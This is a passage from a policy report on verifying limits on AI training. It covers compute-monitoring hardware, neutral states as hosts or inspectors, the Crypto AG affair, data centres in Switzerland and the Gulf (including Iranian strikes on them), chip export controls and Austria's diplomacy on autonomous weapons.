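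Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their recorder to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding comparatively little. Cankaya's target for a full system is less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The target is a guess about what governments and companies would accept, and engineers have not yet shown they can meet it.

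Harack and colleagues say work on the neutral data centre could plausibly begin at once. However, they know of no public solution that would protect such a building from the best-equipped intelligence services, and letting two rivals inspect it would make it harder to secure.

Engineers have tested some of the parts, though on a very small scale:

- Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, used two machines with two chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while generating text, images or video needed less than a megabyte once the model had loaded. A cap on the connection could therefore allow a company to serve customers but not to train. The pair also tried a training method that exchanges data only once every 500 steps. It cut the traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but at one megabyte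 a second even that would take more than a day to send.
- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 while it trained models, answered requests and did work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, the experimenters hid episodes of training inside a declared customer service, which is how a cheat might try to disguise a forbidden run.
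- Two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype network taps, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. The recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed exists only as a specification and a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second. One ordinary data-centre link carries 100 gigabits.

Nobody has combined these parts, and four chips is far short of the 8,000 that a forbidden run would need. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* planned to publish its first design for governance hardware in late 2026 and then support working prototypes.

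### Jobs for a neutral state

Each rival would worry that the other might tamper with a checking centre on its own territory. Harack and colleagues therefore consider a neutral state one of the best sites. Both sides would control the doors and monitor the machines, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if the agreement broke down. The host would gain little power. It could seize the building or refuse entry to staff, but it could not read the data. The rivals could limit the damage from such actions by using several centres in different countries.

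Cankaya proposes holding the audit inside the inspected data centre instead of at a neutral site. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Each side would bring its own computer to repeat the same calculation, and the audit would produce a verdict only if the results matched. Keeping the weights on its own premises is a large advantage for a company that has spent billions on a model, so this version is probably easier for companies to accept. A neutral site would still be useful if the results differed and both sides wanted the work repeated elsewhere.

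Rivals might also move part of their AI development, and the chips it runs on, to a neutral state. A government that then left the agreement would risk losing those chips, which would make its promise more credible. The facility would have to be much more like the large commercial data centres that some small states already host than like a small checking centre. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any interest in giving up chips in this way.

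Inspectors from a neutral state could guard the doors and take recorders away for examination. A random draw chooses the segments, so nobody would have to vote on each inspection as the commission in Korea did. For cases that software can't settle, Harack and colleagues also describe a last resort in which a human assessor would examine the secret data and send out only a yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. The assessor would then accept a ban on working for governments or AI companies for some years or, in the extreme case, live on the site. Rival powers could more easily accept assessors from a country with no frontier developer, though an intelligence service could still recruit them.

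Another option is for a neutral state to have its own recorder, which would hash the same traffic as the two rivals' recorders. If one hash differed from the other two, everyone would know which device to examine. The neutral state would see only hashes, and the developer could check that nothing else left the device. This is probably the easiest neutral-state role for a great power to accept, because the neutral state would learn almost nothing and could not block anything.

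Keeping encryption keys is riskier. A data centre could encrypt every model that leaves it, so that nobody could use the model until the developer and the inspectors had both released their keys. Harack and colleagues mention that neutral parties could hold further keys. If Switzerland held one and every key were required, it could stop an American company from using a model the company had paid for. The United States would be very unlikely to agree to that. Anyone who destroyed the Swiss key would also make the model unusable. If any two of three keys were enough, Switzerland would lose its veto but could help one rival open the other's model, so China would have to be very sure of Swiss neutrality.

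### Trusting a chip instead of a country

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) takes the view that it is "extremely difficult" to find or create an institution that all the major powers would trust with inspections. It proposes using a device instead. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that could read everything going in and out. That processor could certify that a model took less than X FLOP to train without revealing the exact figure. If governments wished, it could also refuse to run a training job that broke the rules.

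If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Regular software updates, for example every three months, would keep the rules current, and a chip that missed one would stop working. The owner, a regulator or a group of states could hold the power to change the rules.

This would remove the need for a neutral inspector in every data centre, but countries would still have to trust whoever manufactures the processor and the case, and whoever controls the updates could switch off a country's AI industry. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting all parties monitor the supply chain. However, a published design does not prove that a finished chip follows it. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available ways of checking chip production and found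 that none gives enough protection alone.

Cankaya goes further and thinks researchers should largely stop trying to make complex chips that two rival states can both trust. In one experiment, researchers built a fault into a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya would have each side rely on its own processors and share only parts simple enough for both to inspect, such as the glass splitters. This approach looks more realistic for the next few years, particularly because it works with chips companies already own. Sealed processors would be the better option later, if an agreement had to cover millions of chips in thousands of places.

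### What Crypto AG means for a neutral hardware maker

The history of Crypto AG gives reason to doubt recorders built in a neutral country. The Swiss company made machines that encrypted diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought it and hid their ownership behind a front in Liechtenstein. The BND left in the early 1990s and the CIA in 2018. The company's roughly 120 customer states included Iran, Libya, Argentina, India and Pakistan.

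Customers noticed little because the machines did encrypt messages. But American experts had weakened the method so that they could recover the text far faster than anyone who did not know the flaw. Some friendly governments received secure versions. The Soviet Union and China never became customers because they suspected the company's links with the West. A Swiss manufacturer of AI recorders would have to win over China, which was right to distrust Swiss cipher machines.

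The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee investigated after journalists exposed the operation in February 2020. Its report that November confirmed that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993, and found that the service later used it to gather its own intelligence. The committee found that the cooperation with the Americans was lawful, but that the Swiss authorities shared political responsibility for what the company did. The service had not told the government, which learned of the affair only in late 2019. A Swiss minister could therefore vouch for a recorder in good faith and be wrong.

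Joint design would address much of this. The two rivals could agree on a published specification and each build a recorder to it, much as Norway and Britain did with their radiation detector. Both recorders would receive the same light from the splitter, so they should produce the same hashes. If one recorder falsified its hashes, they would not match the other's. The developer could also monitor the outgoing cable for anything other than hashes.

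Random selection helps against a manufacturer that rigs only some of its devices. If 10% of a large batch were rigged, inspectors who dismantled 30 devices chosen at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one rigged device, provided they recognised the fault. Random selection would not have exposed Crypto AG, because every machine of a rigged model had the same weakness and most buyers lacked the experts to find it.

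Assigning machines to customers by lottery would have been more useful, because the company could not then have sold secure machines to friends and weak ones to everyone else. But every machine could still have contained a flaw that only the Americans knew how to exploit, without much harm to the United States, so a lottery works only if outsiders can also examine the design.

With these precautions, the manufacturer's nationality matters much less, and a neutral state may be more useful as an examiner than as a manufacturer. The United States and China can take a recorder apart themselves, but most of the states that bought from Crypto AG could not have found the flaw in its machines. Those states would also have to rely on others to tell them what happens in American and Chinese data centres. A laboratory in Switzerland or Norway could dismantle randomly chosen recorders, publish its findings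 and send identical samples to other countries so that they could check those findings.

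## Hosting computing power: Switzerland and the Gulf states

Small states already host computers, but nobody has yet built a data centre where rival powers could check each other's training records. The influence these states gain from hosting depends mostly on who owns the chips and who decides what runs on them.

| What the state offers | What it decides | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
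| Computing time for researchers | Who uses the machine, for what, and what they must publish | The supply of new chips |
| A protected site for another state's data | Whether to sign the treaty, and on what terms | The data, which it may not read |
| A site for a joint international project | Usually one vote among many, and the terms of its treaty with the project | Most of the budget and the research programme |
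| A site for a foreign company's frontier data centre | Land, power, permits, taxes and local law | The chips, the customers and the models |

### Alps and what it can train

Switzerland's main public supercomputer, Alps, belongs to ETH Zurich and runs at the national supercomputing centre in Lugano. It has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 units, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI chip of the H100's generation. Scientists also use Alps for climate research, physics and the life sciences, according to the foreign ministry page *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (About Switzerland, 2026).

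At an H100's peak speed and 40% use, the whole machine could manage

10,752 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second.

| Training run | Where the figure comes from | Time on all of Alps |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 27 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Californian threshold for a frontier model | 9 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Upper end of Stauffacher's proposed treaty threshold | 7.4 years |

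These times assume that no one else is using the machine. The Swiss AI Initiative, through which the country's universities develop large models, gets a little over 20 million chip-hours a year. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even if it used all that time on one model, it would need more than three years to reach the Californian threshold.

By early 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 chips in Memphis, each about as powerful as those in Alps. Together they could have done in two weeks what would take Alps nine months. The largest sites have grown since and draw hundreds of megawatts, while Alps draws less than ten.

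Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would fit in the fast memory of about a dozen of Alps's chips. Switzerland could therefore evaluate the largest open-weight models on a small part of a machine it already owns.

### An open model and a network for sharing computers

In September 2025 ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL and the supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on Alps. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the run needed about

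6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is below even the European threshold. The whole of Alps could have done the calculation in 17 days, but the team had at most about 4,000 chips, which would have taken a month and a half.

Apertus is more useful for its openness than for its power. Most "open" models are released with little besides their weights, but the Swiss team also published the training data and methods. A researcher who finds that Apertus can explain how to make a poison can search the data for the source, then retrain a small version without it to see whether that ability disappears. This is valuable for safety research, but it gives Switzerland no say over what OpenAI or Alibaba trains.

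Switzerland launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at Davos in January 2024 to share computing power and expertise with countries that have little of either. Its partners include the two Swiss universities, the Lugano centre, the Finnish centre that runs the LUMI supercomputer, and Data Science Africa, a network of African researchers. Alexandre Fasel, a state secretary at the Swiss foreign ministry, said in January 2026 that states from Africa, Europe and Asia were already taking part.

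ICAIN's achievements are hard to judge. About Switzerland's description lists its computers and universities, but no finished projects and no figure for the computing time foreign partners have received. A yearly count of chip-hours given to researchers abroad would be a simple measure of its progress. If the number were substantial, ICAIN would be a working example of the access to AI that Stauffacher thinks poorer countries will demand in return for accepting limits.

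### Embassies for data

Estonia wanted to keep copies of its most important public records where a cyberattack or an invasion would not reach them. In 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg, which houses the copies in a government data centre. Monaco later made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg.

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars a host government from entering an embassy or reading its archives and official correspondence. Because a server room does no diplomatic work, Estonia and Luxembourg wrote comparable protections into their own treaty. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian server room without consent, and its courts may not order a search or seizure there. Estonia wanted Luxembourg to have no say over the data, and Luxembourg has promised this.

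The World Economic Forum hopes to extend this idea from stored records to AI. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) summarises a discussion at Davos on 20 January 2026, where Fasel called for a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies" so that states wouldn't have to negotiate every arrangement from scratch. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, argued on economic grounds that a country short of water and electricity can't easily import them but can put its data centre in a country that has both. The Forum planned to launch a draft framework in Jeddah that April and consult on it for a year.

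Cathy Li, who leads the Forum's work on AI, said each government should first decide which data may leave the country. She suggested keeping training and training data at home and running the finished model on computers abroad. This would suit a government whose training data is secret, but it would help less with a chatbot for public services, because a citizen's question about a disability payment may contain more sensitive information than anything in the training data.

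#### When the operator answers to someone else

Immunity of this kind binds only the host. Suppose Kenya kept its tax records in Zurich on servers run by an American cloud company. Swiss police would have to stay out, but under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court could order the company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The company could contest the order and Kenya could claim immunity in the American court, but the Swiss treaty would not settle the matter. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's approval.

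An operator with no American parent avoids most of this problem. Encryption also helps if only the foreign government holds the keys, because the operator can then hand over only files it can't read. This protection is harder to maintain for AI, because a chip normally has to decrypt data before processing it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure, but the government then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is usually American.

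A data centre for checking rivals' AI training would need the same protections as Estonia's server room, and a more careful choice of operator.

### Who would host a "CERN for AI"?

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, proposed a "CERN for AI" in Geneva in 2017, and the phrase has been popular since. Its advocates mean very different things by it. GCSP's *CERN for AI* (2025), which introduced a debate at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, asks whether such a body should train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do basic research, including on safety. It also asks whether the body should be a single facility, a distributed network or a way of sharing costs. Only a single facility needs a host, and ICAIN, which also compares itself to CERN, is a network.

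Geneva is an obvious candidate for a central site because it has CERN and most of the diplomats a new body would need. The stronger argument for a small or neutral host comes from Harack and colleagues, who suggest that rivals could place chips on neutral soil as a pledge. Most calls for a "CERN for AI" have the less demanding aim of pooling money and talent among countries that already trust each other, and those countries could just as well choose a site in France or Germany.

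Hosting would also give a state less control than one might expect. Each member of CERN has one vote in its council, so hosting gives Switzerland no more votes than Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget. The host gains contracts, jobs and trained people, and it can gain some diplomatic standing. For example, Jordan, a country of about 11 million people, hosts SESAME, a research centre whose members have included both Iran and Israel.

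CERN's founding convention excludes work for military purposes and requires the organisation to publish its results. Those terms suit research on how to test or control AI models, but not frontier training. The members could hardly publish the weights of a model that might help someone build a weapon, and they would have to agree on who could use it. Cost also differs, since the first gigawatt of the campus under construction in Abu Dhabi is priced at $30 billion, roughly twenty years of CERN's budget.

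### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has about 11 million inhabitants, slightly more than the usual limit for a small state, and far more money and cheap energy than most small states. During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE unveiled a computing campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a first phase of one gigawatt and called the plan the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the president's brother, Sheikh Tahnoun, leads the project with American partners.

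By late 2026 builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, and engineers were starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. So none of the planned five gigawatts was in service. If each recent Nvidia chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, the two buildings could power around 100,000 chips. Together, at 10²⁰ useful operations a second, those chips would pass the Californian threshold in 12 days.

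To get access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology, the UAE accepted American conditions that it cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also said that American companies would operate the data centres in the UAE. The UAE has secured a great deal of computing power on these terms, but it has given up the chance to be a host that China could trust.

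The UAE still needs tenants for its campus. It expected OpenAI to be the first and eventually to take a fifth of it. The deal was apparently stalled in September 2026 because OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to a newspaper report that BenLurkin (2026) reposted as *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*. OpenAI is still interested in the country. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes new agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies.

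A host country could regulate AI directly by requiring any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP on its territory to report the run or let inspectors count the chips. But a company that disliked the rule could train elsewhere, and governments that compete to host these companies have a reason not to be the first to impose one. A host could also threaten to cut off the electricity, though few companies would build there again afterwards.

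### Data centres under fire

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, and soon targeted American data centres too.

| Date | Target | What is known | Reason Iran gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed two direct hits in the UAE and damage from a nearby strike in Bahrain | To find out how the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work |
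| 1 April | An Amazon facility in Bahrain | Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire | Support for enemy military and intelligence operations |
| 2 April (date of claim) | Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain | Neither company immediately commented | The killing of Iranians |
| By 21 July | Amazon in Bahrain | Amazon's status page did not confirm a strike | American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin |

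Accounts differ slightly on the dates of the first three strikes. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) puts all three on 1 March, while W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) spreads them over two days. The strike of 1 April may have hit the headquarters of Batelco, the telecommunications company that manages Amazon's systems in Bahrain, rather than a building of Amazon's own, according to a Financial Times report cited in Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). IntelliNews could not verify the 2 April claims by Iran's Revolutionary Guards that it reported in *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*.

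Like Iran, American and Israeli forces treated data centres as targets. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that they bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March.

The March strikes interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Cloud companies normally protect customers by dividing each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the attack disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so backup plans designed for the loss of one zone failed.

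Amazon first estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that on 15 September Amazon gave up on part of the task because it could not recover anything stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

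#### Did hosting make these countries targets?

Bahrain and the UAE both host American troops, so Iran would probably have attacked them even if they had no data centres. The strikes therefore show that an enemy may add data centres to its list of targets, but they don't show that a data centre would draw a country like Switzerland into a war.

Iran's stated reason is more worrying for a neutral host, because it concerned what the computers were doing. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the American armed forces run some of their work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for intelligence tasks. It is not known whether the damaged sites did any of that work. Under the law of war, an attacker may strike a civilian building only if its use contributes effectively to military action, destroying it brings a definite military advantage, and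 the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* points out that armies can't reliably tell whether, or how much, an enemy is using a large commercial cloud.

A host state often can't tell how the computers on its territory are being used. Switzerland could forbid military work in a foreign company's data centre, but it could not check encrypted jobs without the kind of inspection that customers pay to avoid. It can tell much more easily with Alps, its national supercomputer, where it knows the users and their projects, or with a facility used only to check AI training records.

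The damage also affected people outside the conflict. Stauffacher warns that countries whose banks and public services depend on foreign cloud services are exposed to wars they have no part in. He dates the Gulf strikes to June, although Amazon had reported the damage in March. The discrepancy does not affect his point.

The UAE is redesigning its campus. Reuters' sources told The Straits Times that later phases will probably be spread across separate data centres around the country, with air defences and some buildings underground. The most sensitive facilities may go inside mountains. The first phase is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that marked the site as a potential target. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

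### Chips that need Washington's permission

Even a host that avoids war depends on American export policy, because American companies design nearly all of the best AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Finland and Norway, could buy chips without a national limit. China and other adversaries could buy almost none. Most other countries, including Switzerland, Austria, Singapore and the UAE, could each buy about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, or twice that if they signed an agreement with Washington.

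Neutrality alone did not decide which countries were capped, since Ireland is neutral and was among the eighteen exempt countries. The cap was nearly five times the size of Alps, the Swiss supercomputer. It would have allowed a frontier training run of about two months, but not a site on the scale of the Abu Dhabi campus.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. That left the controls of 2022 and 2023 in place. Under those controls, American exporters generally needed no licence to sell AI chips to a Swiss or Singaporean customer, unless the customer's parent company was based in China or another restricted country. They needed one for sales to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. According to the report that BenLurkin reposted, the UAE eventually won the same access as European countries.

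The November 2026 restrictions on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad matter most to a neutral host. A Swiss or Singaporean data centre full of American chips can't freely serve both the United States and China. A "CERN for AI" with Chinese members would face the same problem. Washington would have to approve the project, and could reconsider each time the machines needed replacing.

A host that bought Chinese chips instead would depend on China's government rather than America's, and might lose its American supply. The greater difficulty is that a large data centre takes years to plan and pay for, and US export rules can change faster than that. In less than two years, Washington announced a cap on chip exports to Switzerland, withdrew it and then tightened a different set of controls.

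### What a small state can keep going

Research computing is the easiest offer to sustain. Replacing all of Alps's chips at about $30,000 each would cost some $320 million, which a rich country can afford every five or six years. If the United States blocked sales of new chips, Alps would still run, and it could be used to test open models long after it became too slow to train competitive ones.

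Even a country as small as Luxembourg can also host a data embassy, because storing records takes few advanced chips. The host should use an operator that foreign courts cannot easily compel, and governments that store records there should keep further copies in other countries. Amazon's customers in Bahrain learned in September why distant backups matter.

Switzerland could offer a joint international project land, legal protection and its experience with CERN within a few years. But it can't make the great powers interested, and nothing in the public record suggests that the United States or China wants such a site. A safety research centre shared by willing countries is more plausible than a shared frontier laboratory, and would need much less hardware.

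A foreign company's frontier data centre is the hardest of the four to sustain, and many small states could not supply the electricity for one on the scale planned in Abu Dhabi. Running five gigawatts all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, roughly three-quarters of Switzerland's consumption. Norway has more power to spare, and in July 2025 the companies Nscale and Aker announced a 230-megawatt site near Narvik with OpenAI as its intended first customer. Such a site can make commercial sense for a NATO member, which is already allied with the United States. A neutral state would have to accept American conditions on the site's chips and customers, and the site could become a military target, while the company and Washington kept control of the models.

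## Austria's campaign for rules on autonomous weapons

A small state can campaign for a new rule without the American chips it would need to host a frontier data centre or the invitation it would need to inspect one. Austria has campaigned for years for rules on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in asking for treaty negotiations, and since 2023 it has led the effort at the United Nations.

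Austria wants a binding international rule on autonomous weapons, a use of AI, though many of these weapons run on much simpler software than a frontier model. Its diplomats know a method that has already produced two treaties on other weapons.

### How a norm spreads

Political scientists call a shared standard of proper conduct a norm. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a new norm into three stages.

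1. **Emergence.** Norm entrepreneurs, often activists with an organisation behind them, persuade the first governments. They usually do this by describing a familiar thing in a new way. Campaigners against landmines talked about farmers and children losing their legs, where generals had talked about defending borders.
2. **Cascade.** Once enough governments have adopted the norm, others follow quickly, largely because they care about their reputation.
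3. **Internalisation.** Officials, soldiers and lawyers take the norm for granted and follow it out of habit.

Finnemore and Sikkink found that a cascade seldom began before about a third of the world's states, or about 65 states today, had adopted the norm. They also called a state "critical" if the norm could not achieve its purpose without that state. A country that made or laid landmines could be critical to a norm against them, while a country that had none could not.

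Small states often campaign for new international norms because doing so takes only a few experienced diplomats, a conference budget and good relations with activists. They also rely more on international law than countries that can defend themselves. They rarely own much of what they want to ban, which makes it easy for them to start a campaign but makes their example less impressive to a great power.

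### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a framework to which governments add protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The process has occasionally worked, as in 1995, when members banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. But in 1996 they could agree only to tighten restrictions on anti-personnel mines rather than ban them.

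That October, Canada held a meeting in Ottawa for governments that wanted a complete ban. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft, and campaigners took part in the meetings. The final negotiations in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, among other changes, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

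Norway repeated the method ten years later for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode until someone touches them. CCW members had again failed to agree on negotiations, so Norway gathered willing governments in Oslo in February 2007. They held one of their later rounds in Vienna, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
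|---|---|---|
| Signed from | December 1997 | December 2008 |
| Parties after recent withdrawals | About 160 | About 110 |
| Absent | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, both Koreas | The same states, and also Ukraine, Brazil, Poland and Finland |
| Destroyed by parties | More than 55 million mines | All declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions |

The organisers expected stigma to influence the countries that did not join, and for a long time it seemed to. Of the more than 50 countries that had once made anti-personnel mines, about 40 stopped. The United States did not join, but it barely used such mines after 1991. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them, citing falling orders and the political climate.

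Casualties also fell, though probably largely because several wars ended and old minefields were cleared. *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey by campaigners, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. By 2024 the figure was back above 6,000, and many of the victims were in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine.

The stigma against cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines weakened once a large war made them look useful. Russia has used both extensively in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved a delivery of anti-personnel mines in 2024. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to withdraw from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia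 and argued that they might need mines to slow an invasion. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties, but its border is much shorter than Finland's. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, so its departure is strong evidence that even a norm in the third stage can be reversed. The withdrawals don't undo the treaties' earlier effects, since most parties have stayed and the destroyed mines cannot hurt anyone.

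### Austria at the General Assembly

UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but Russia cannot veto them. Austria has used a series of them to count its supporters and ask for slightly more each year. Governments vote first in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly.

| Year | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly | Opponents | Main request |
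|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali and Russia, plus Niger in committee | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea and Russia | Talks in New York open to every state |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States in committee | Completion of the Geneva group's work, with a view to negotiations |
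| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Due in December | The same five as in 2025 | Negotiations on an instrument |

The vote totals have hardly changed, but the United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025. India opposed the first resolution but abstained on the second. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland abstained in 2024, as did China and Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The first four would soon leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which suggests that fear of Russia had begun to affect their view of weapons law in general.

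Between the first two votes, Austria held a conference in Vienna in April 2024 called "Humanity at the Crossroads", which more than 140 states attended. Foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg said this was this generation's "Oppenheimer moment", referring to the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bomb. As in the landmine campaign, Austria invited governments, the Red Cross and activists to the same conference so that the humanitarian argument would get as much attention as the military one.

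Austria also had support from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In a joint appeal with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross in October 2023, Guterres asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2023). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) instead describes 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Governments have missed the deadline under either description.

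### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument, by consensus and without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair developed a "rolling text" and revised it after each session. In September 2025, 42 countries said this text was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

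Most supporters of a treaty want two kinds of rules. One would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because users cannot predict or control their effects. The other would restrict the remaining weapons, perhaps by limiting their targets, the area they cover or how long they operate, so that a person stays in control. The reach of a ban depends heavily on how it defines the banned weapons. China has said it favours a ban, but its 2022 definition covers only weapons that hardly any army would want, since one of its conditions is that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started.

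On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, which Geo News describes as a first step towards treaty talks (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). To reach agreement, they accepted many deletions by American and Russian negotiators. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They wanted a draft of what would be the CCW's sixth protocol before the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the coming review conference's committees, suggested taking until 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

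The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the wording as supporters of a treaty tried to win over Russia and the United States:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028.
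2. By Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what the term meant.
3. During the night, the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates considered a promise to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions.
5. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

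The experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold, writing for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, diplomats told the newspaper that the Russians were deliberately stalling, while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept, though they too opposed binding rules.

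Jurist reports that the Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward", and negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The disagreement partly reflects the parties' different roles. Thöni had to find words that Russia would accept, and ending the week without an agreement would have damaged the CCW. Austria could have preferred no agreement to a weak one because it had already run a campaign outside the CCW.

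#### Why the votes were not enough

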